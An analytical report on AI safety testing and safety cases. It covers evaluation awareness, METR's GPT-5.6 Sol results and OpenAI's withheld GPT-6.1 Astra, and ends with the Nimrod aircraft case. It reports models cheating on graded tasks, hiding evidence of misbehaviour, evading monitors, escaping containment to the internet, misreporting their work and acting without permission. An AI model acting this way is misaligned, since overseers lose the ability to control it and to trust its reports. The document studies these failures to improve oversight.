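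Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. They gave twelve models transcripts from a set of 746, of which 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript. They chose the questions separately for each model to bring out its full ability. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The benchmark didn't measure whether models act on what they recognise, but the results suggest that realistic tests are getting harder to build.

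### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled human. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

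The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks represent the discarded ones |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | A result reached by cheating shows the same ability as honest work |

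METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This probably understates ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Anthropic found a small example in BrowseComp, a test of web research, where Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had reached 11 answers by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. Eleven problems from a different model are not enough to correct METR's figure, but they show that a model can cheat on problems it is able to solve.

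Counting cheating as success makes some sense if the worry is hacking, since finding and exploiting a flaw is part of the dangerous skill. But it is a poor measure of sustained work, because a model that copies the answer to a long programming task has not shown that it can do the programming. METR also considers 270 hours far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

Discarding the attempts is not a neutral compromise, because it removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two days to more than five years of full-time human work. More runs could narrow the interval around each estimate, but METR could not use them to determine which treatment of the attempts was right. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below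 Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it well ahead of every other model.

METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

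This is a reasonable inference, but it depends on the quality of the supplied scores and on the assumption that the trend continued. It would be least reliable for a model that made an unexpected leap, which is the case a safety test most needs to catch. METR's conclusion is also narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model does not reach even the lower High threshold for self-improvement.

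OpenAI had found and shared incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection.

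This argument has some merit, since a monitoring system that finds nothing may be failing to detect misconduct. But catching clumsy misconduct is weak evidence that the same system would catch careful misconduct. METR accepts that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

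METR was also not fully independent. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Treating the danger as present

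A developer can reasonably stop running a test that is no longer informative. But stopping doesn't justify signing off on the model, because the question the test was supposed to answer is still open. One response is to act as if the answer were bad.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under this "cannot rule out" rule, a developer whose test is too poor to settle the question must apply the stricter protections, so it has a reason to build a better test.

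By February 2026, Anthropic was applying the idea less uniformly. It could easily rule out its next threshold for automated research when a model scored below certain levels on benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. A model crosses the threshold if it can fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, based mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher. Some, however, thought it could with sufficiently powerful supporting software. An experimental version of such software had more than doubled the model's performance on one task.

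Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had declared that the model had not crossed the research automation threshold. Its policy required such a report and ASL-3 security for models that crossed the threshold, and the security was already in place.

Anthropic did not do the same for weapons. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made critical errors. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next threshold and kept the existing ASL-3 protections, but it called the case "less clear" than it would like and admitted to substantial uncertainty. Perhaps the weapons evidence was stronger, or perhaps stricter protections would have been much more burdensome than a report. Either way, the rule doesn't set how much doubt triggers the safeguards. No test rules out a danger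 completely, so the developer must decide, and Anthropic did so after seeing the results.

Zvi, who later made a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2, argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. This goes slightly too far. Anthropic's tests are early proxies, meant to rule out a dangerous ability in models that fail them. A model that passes may still lack the ability, just as a pupil who can do algebra may be unable to do calculus. But Zvi is right that the tests can no longer rule the ability out once a model passes them. A developer that then replaces a fixed score with its own impressions has loosened its stopping rule.

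Presuming danger is harder when the worry is the model's goals, because no obvious safeguard makes a scheming model safe. The best a developer can do is argue that the model could not do much damage even if it tried. Anthropic's sabotage report partly takes this approach. METR's (2026) review sets out the report's main claims. Anthropic claims that its assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. Evaluation awareness could undermine both claims. Anthropic also claims that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with monitoring and security, make ambitious sabotage very difficult, which could be true even if the model had bad goals.

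The evidence for these limits also has gaps. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice before release, but elicited the ability so poorly that it lost confidence in the result and had no replacement test ready. In another test, the model completed a harmful side task undetected 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning.

### Building better tests or using other evidence

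A developer can also keep the question open until someone builds a test that answers it. Apollo Research says that outside evaluators need access to a model's raw reasoning, its internal activity and versions with fewer safeguards, and should be able to suppress evaluation awareness where the developer can. Apollo has an interest in getting this access, but the o3 experiment supports the request, since nobody could have edited the model's reasoning through an ordinary user account. Apollo also wants evaluators to assume that awareness always materially affects tests run without deeper access. The evidence doesn't show that it always does, but the assumption is a sensible default for safety claims, because wrongly dismissing the effect is more dangerous than wrongly assuming it.

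Fixing METR's problem requires closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. METR also suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may help. However, a capable model may find new loopholes in the repaired tasks. Better tests also take time, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten days after giving Apollo the second checkpoint. If a developer releases a model before the better test is ready, the test can inform only decisions made after the release.

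The remaining option is to get evidence elsewhere, most naturally from real use. Joey KL, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposes gradual deployment and beta testing as an extra layer of assurance, since models cannot easily mistake real work for a test. Anthropic already draws on pilot use inside and outside the company. But a beta test exposes real people and systems to whatever the earlier tests missed. It is much better suited to finding frequent, reversible failures than a rare catastrophe, and a scheming model might wait until the trial was over to misbehave.

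OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model to test it without exposing users to it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay forecast only two statistically significant changes, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in disallowed mental-health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even these may partly reflect chance, because OpenAI did not correct for making many comparisons.

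Using real conversations only partly solves the recognition problem. When Li and colleagues showed models real coding sessions, every model judged those written by Claude more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages didn't remove the difference. More importantly, replayed chats about sex or mental health provide no evidence of whether a model would sabotage research. Other evidence can replace a failed test only if it concerns the same danger, and METR's benchmark scores at least met that condition.

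For severe dangers, a developer should therefore presume the worst until a better test or relevant outside evidence justifies relaxing that presumption. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, standardising access for independent evaluators and strengthening safeguards after release. These measures would make the presumption easier to maintain, because developers would have more ways to resolve the doubt and to limit the damage if they were wrong.

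### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

Apollo and METR both explained why readers should not rely on their results. *Declare and Justify*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes requiring similar disclosure from developers whenever they use tests to argue that a model is safe. Developers would publish and justify each assumption behind their tests, and outside experts would review the justifications. Regulators would halt development if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

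For an existing model, a developer would have to justify at least three assumptions: that its testers considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Apollo's case shows why the list should also explicitly include the assumption that the model behaves the same when it suspects a test. METR's case concerns the third assumption, because nobody knows what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done on the tasks where it cheated.

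The main argument for the proposal is that it prevents a developer from treating an uninformative test as a pass. The developer must first show that the model would have revealed the danger, so reporting that nothing was found is not enough to pass. Reviewers can also dispute a stated assumption much more easily than an overall impression that testing went well. Barnett and Thiergart would still let developers run tests whose assumptions they cannot justify, but would not let them use those tests to claim safety.

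Developers could not currently meet the standard for some of the most serious risks. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, because testers can compare their own efforts with those of realistic attackers. For a model acting on its own, testers must come close to the true limit of its abilities, and it is unclear how anyone could show that they had. The model might also find ways to cause harm that no human would think of. If applied strictly, the rule could therefore halt the development of advanced models until the science improves. Barnett and Thiergart accept this consequence, but a government that doesn't will be tempted to let reviewers approve weak justifications.

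Their paper also requires the assumptions to hold "with very high probability" for high-risk systems, but it leaves reviewers to judge this without a number or a method for estimating one. Two competent reviewers could read the same experiments on Opus 4.6 and disagree about whether the model's awareness of being tested mattered. Developers also cannot declare assumptions they don't know they are making.

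## OpenAI's safety cases and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In a safety case, the developer must set out the whole argument from the test results to the claim of safety, which is more than the declared assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart propose. OpenAI began requiring safety cases in 2026, after its models had twice escaped the environments meant to contain them. In the same period it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in the company's own safety tests.

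### Two escapes and two pauses

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned RL run stayed on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment". That condition doesn't specify how much evidence is needed, so only OpenAI could decide when it had enough.

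OpenAI also set a rule for monitoring alerts that suggest a model has crossed a critical security boundary. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline exploited a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, to query a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, staff exceeded the limit by roughly two hours.

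The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

On 29 September, during this pause, OpenAI published guidelines for RL training. The Indian Express lists recommendations such as storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and setting blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests. The guidelines also endorse safety cases, but only cover RL training. OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk also covers internal use and public release, and describes having the company's strongest models attack the containment system to find gaps.

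By then, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). On 9 November, the company had announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, as reported in Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The company planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not.

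GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse in two areas, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by going ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

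The press accounts give no scores and don't name the tests, but the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests what they may have been. It includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it declines to exploit a honeypot (a planted temptation), and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI probably ran similar tests on both versions, since it described the newer one as a regression.

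It is also unclear who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the outcome to journalists. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership makes decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee, but that procedure mainly covers dangerous abilities, and the problem with this model was its behavior. The November post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether that review is required.

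Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to withhold the model as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. His explanation suggests that this was as much a product decision as a safety one.

OpenAI also did not publicly state what would allow release. CBS News quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with users. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that stops at every obstacle stays within its authority but gets little done. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on such "laziness". A useful release condition would therefore need both a limit on unauthorised actions and a minimum level of persistence. Otherwise, a developer could pass the safety test with a model that refuses to do anything difficult.

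GPT-6.1 Astra may never be released, because OpenAI hoped to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning for future versions. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "blocker deception". Since the September accounts give no pass mark, outsiders can't use them to check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its test results, which is better evidence that the tests matter than any policy document. But withholding a model from customers protects only against harm that customers do with it or that it does while working for them. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the year's incidents arose in the company's internal evaluations, and that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally.

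### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a top claim about an outcome, for example that training a particular model will not cause unacceptable harm outside the company. Buhl and colleagues insist on outcomes because a developer can follow every recommended procedure and still build something dangerous. The developer divides the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The developer also states the context in which the argument holds, such as the model, users and safeguards. Finally, the developer records and answers the objections (which safety engineers often call defeaters) to each claim.

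Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds this fault in a published framework for AI cyber risks, which uses evidence alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. If a model fails 100 hacking exercises, the developer still has to explain why those failures show that the model could not carry out some other attack.

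The September incident can serve as a small example. Suppose a developer wants to claim that if a model in training reaches the internet, the run will end within an hour. Other sub-claims would cover how likely an escape is and how much damage the model could do in that hour.

| Part of the case | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | If a model in training reaches the internet, the run ends within an hour |
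| Argument | An alert takes 15 minutes, a decision at most 30 minutes and a shutdown at most 35 seconds, which adds up to less than 46 minutes |
| Evidence | The time of the September alert, the staff rule on alerts and measurements of the shutdown system |
| Context | Research jobs that run through the shutdown system, with monitoring on, for models no more capable than those already tested |
| Objection | In September, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert |

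The arithmetic is right, but the case is incomplete. The 15-minute figure comes from a single incident, and nothing shows that the next alert will be as fast. The 35-second figure is more solid, but it is measured from when someone orders the shutdown. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved very little time.

The developer could answer that the monitoring system can now order the shutdown itself, as Control Room allows. To support this, the developer might stage escapes and time the system's response. If the system stopped all of 20 staged escapes in time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation for clean records. The staged escapes would also need to resemble real ones, which a capable model might deliberately make hard to spot.

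An outside reviewer might then object that the monitoring itself is flawed. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In a safety case, the objection should stay open until an independent party tests the fixes.

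Even a perfect answer would not settle the top claim. The developer would also need to complete the sub-claim about damage, because a one-hour limit is of little use if the model can do serious damage in ten minutes. If the developer continued training the model until it was more capable than those already tested, the stated context would no longer apply, and the developer would have to reopen the case.

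### An aspiration and a requirement

In its September guidelines, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It said they were hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

The industries OpenAI names have much more practice with safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Engineers there are supposed to begin the case when development starts and maintain it until the system leaves service. Aircraft engineers fire birds at engines, but that test is only one step in a long argument about how they designed the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues note that an aircraft is not safe to fly merely because it didn't crash in testing.

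Another difference is who can refuse approval. Buhl and colleagues explain that a regulator sometimes both reviews the safety case and makes the decision, for instance when an operator needs a licence. The operator must then persuade someone who gains nothing by approving it. OpenAI set its own requirement, and its leadership can decide that the company has met it.

OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting that its cases fall short of the nuclear standard, but it has made safety cases compulsory while rigour remains an aspiration. Researchers who need an approved safety case before they can run a job have a strong incentive to produce one that will pass. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. Reviewers accepted the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft with hazards still open. Publishing how many cases the approvers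 reject would be a simple check on OpenAI's system.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases, even in older industries, though most practitioners believe in them. So aviation gives AI developers a demanding model, but following it wouldn't guarantee that their systems are safe.

### When is a safety case complete?

Someone could always raise another objection to the one-hour claim. On one view, the developer must therefore use informed judgement to decide when to stop, because no checklist can anticipate what a new system will do. On the opposing view, a case is complete only when an independent reviewer can't find an unanswered objection.

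Developers' judgement is valuable because the people who trained a model usually know best which of its behaviours are strange. Buhl and colleagues, writing in October 2024, before any of these incidents, argue that very specific commitments may be inappropriate for future models, which nobody understands well yet. They see flexibility as a strength of safety cases because it lets developers use their own expertise and choose methods that suit the system. Feakins and colleagues, who disagree with them about much else, also oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards.

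However, neither paper lets the developer decide alone. Buhl and colleagues describe review by an independent third party as typical. Outside review makes sense because a developer can't record an objection it hasn't thought of, and it has commercial reasons not to look hard for objections.

Some critics believe that writing a safety case makes this worse. Feakins and colleagues discuss an argument by one of them, Greenblatt, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team told to argue that its model is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that in a proper safety case, engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development. Safety cases should work this way, but a company racing to release a model may not write one like that. An outsider whose job is to find objections is probably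 a better remedy.

The reviewer's standard also has a weakness, because finding no unanswered objection is a negative result, like a test that finds no danger. It may mean that the case is sound, or that the reviewer was inexperienced, short of time or unable to see the relevant records. One could measure how reliably a reviewer finds errors, as testers do for an evaluation, by planting a few serious errors in a safety case and counting how many the reviewer catches.

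The opposite risk is that a reviewer keeps raising trivial objections and the case never closes. The developer and reviewer could agree beforehand on what counts as answering an objection. If they still disagree, the person who signs off could explain in writing why they are proceeding despite the objection, so that others can later judge whether the decision was reasonable.

Feakins and colleagues would object to calling any safety case "complete". They criticise a paper by Bowen and colleagues, which took British military standards to mean that once a developer has one compelling safety case, "testing can stop". They reply that in safety engineering, evaluation continues after release until engineers retire the system. They are right about the practice, but a developer still has to decide on a particular day whether to start a training run, and a safety case can be complete enough for that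 decision even if it needs revision a week later.

They mainly object that developers write AI safety cases too late. They think the existing literature treats a system as safe because its developer can't find problems just before release. This is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who mention that some industries write the case before development and update it throughout a system's life. But the criticism applies well to Astra. If GPT-6.2 passes the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, OpenAI will have shown that it fixed the behaviour those tests measure. A fuller case would also explain what in training made GPT-6.1 more deceptive, and why that cause is gone.

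A fuller safety case would also cover the organisation. Feakins and colleagues reject the idea that arguments about a company's culture are relevant only for weak models, because the safety of a powerful and opaque model depends more on the people around it. Evidence about OpenAI's culture is disputed. California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's allegation that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on the allegation, but a reviewer of the one-hour claim would want to know whether staff feel free to stop an expensive run.

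OpenAI has since proposed that companies should not make this decision entirely by themselves. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits that developers could pass only after showing sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one common metric. Perplexity is easy to compare, but it measures capability, so it could at most indicate when developers need better safeguards. Someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

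### What the embedded evaluators can see

An independent reviewer can find unanswered objections only with access to the company's records and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has promised a METR team the same access. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

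OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for the pilot review that found the monitoring flaw. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

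On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The terms below come from the company's and assessors' announcements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
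| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower than METR's own proposal, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

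Apollo's assignment looks much like part of a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of known attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have detected one. The first claim calls for the kind of evidence that Feakins and colleagues find missing from AI safety cases, since it concerns how the developer made the model.

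Apollo also has better publication terms than the pilot reviewers had. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may report that refusal.

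But the assessors can see much less than an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

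OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions, which outsiders could not find out for GPT-6.1 Astra.

thezvi notes that, for now, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In the one-hour example, the weakest step was the staff's response to an alert. An assessor with model checkpoints and training data could learn a lot about the model without learning why the September run continued for so long. The staff's messages from that afternoon would probably be more informative. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

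### Whether the reviewers are independent

Evaluators with full access could still have a conflict of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues were helping to sell. The companies' press releases didn't mention this potential conflict.

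METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed other ties to them. It gets access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses, and it says this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with the companies' employees. These disclosures make METR look worse than an evaluator that discloses nothing, which is unfair because readers can only allow for conflicts they know about.

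The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment. The work may well make models safer, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's safety case has withstood outside scrutiny.

Companies can also weaken a review by limiting its time. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra, but it got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and define how extensive they must be.

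Reviewers without any ties are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before he evaluated AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. People who fear such catastrophes may be too quick to see danger. In a reviewer whose job is to find objections, that bias is less worrying than a wish to please the developer, as long as the developer can answer the objections in public.

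The financial tie is probably the easiest of these ties to loosen. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They prefer the model of the German TÜV, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a joint inspection association after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. If AI companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the reviewers, no company could punish a critical reviewer by hiring another. The reviewers would still depend on the industry as a whole, so a government might have to pay part of the cost.

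## The Nimrod safety case, accepted with hazards still open

The independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, approved the work without reading the reports. On 2 September 2006, about a year and a half after the Ministry of Defence completed the case, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, led an independent review of the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a safety case made with proper skill and care would have found the danger and prevented the loss (executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). He also found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe, so the case is a good test of how much a sincere belief in safety should count.

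### Fuel next to a hot pipe

The fire started in an enclosed bay beside a fuel tank, low in the fuselage. A duct through the bottom of the bay carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. The duct also ran close to fuel pipes, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, so escaped fuel could touch metal at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

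The danger grew in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, although it could have leaked from a coupling. Its source remains uncertain because investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site, with enemy forces nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

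### Who made the safety case

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team managed the project and carried out the third phase, in which it decided how serious the remaining risks were. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

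The ministry's own team made the final mistake about the fatal hazard, so Haddon-Cave (2017) oversimplified when he told nuclear engineers, in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer.

BAE's engineers were supposed to list the ways the aircraft could suffer a catastrophe, assess each one and show how to control it. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were "Open", meaning the engineers had not finished dealing with them, and 30% were "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. Some hazards were in both groups. For many of the open and unclassified hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation that someone should do further work.

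BAE nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The customer accepted the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint session.

### What the documents said about the fatal hazard

BAE listed the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct as Hazard H73, although Haddon-Cave says that the safety case missed the key dangers. BAE had not assessed the hazard properly, and H73 was open and unclassified at handover. The safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay.

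The project team then classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the coroner's inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had rated an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He said the rating should have been higher. That rating probably explains the team's conclusion, since even a catastrophic hazard can seem tolerable if it is unlikely enough.

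In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave called this a missed "wake up call". The safety case was due to close four months later, so the team still had time to reconsider its assumptions about the duct.

Changing the entry from "Open" and "Unclassified" to "Tolerable" made it more complete but also more misleading. Readers could at least tell from the earlier labels that work remained, but they would take "Tolerable" to mean that someone had done the work and found the risk acceptable. An AI developer would make the same mistake by changing "not yet tested" to "low risk" because the release date had arrived.

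### Why the checks failed

The ministry had several opportunities to catch the mistake. The table combines the findings in the Review's executive summary with those in Haddon-Cave's speech.

| Check | What should have happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | BAE assesses every hazard | BAE rushed the work, made factual errors and left H73 unresolved |
| Project management | The ministry's team supervises BAE | The team delegated the job to a relatively junior person without adequate oversight |
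| Customer review | The team checks the reports before accepting them | The team did not read them carefully or check the work in another way |
| Independent advice | QinetiQ checks the risk ratings and the evidence | QinetiQ never clarified its role and signed off without reading any of BAE's reports |
| Safety audit | An independent safety adviser audits the case | The team did not properly appoint one |
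| Operators' knowledge | Air and ground crews explain how they use the aircraft | Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and very few people there knew the case existed |

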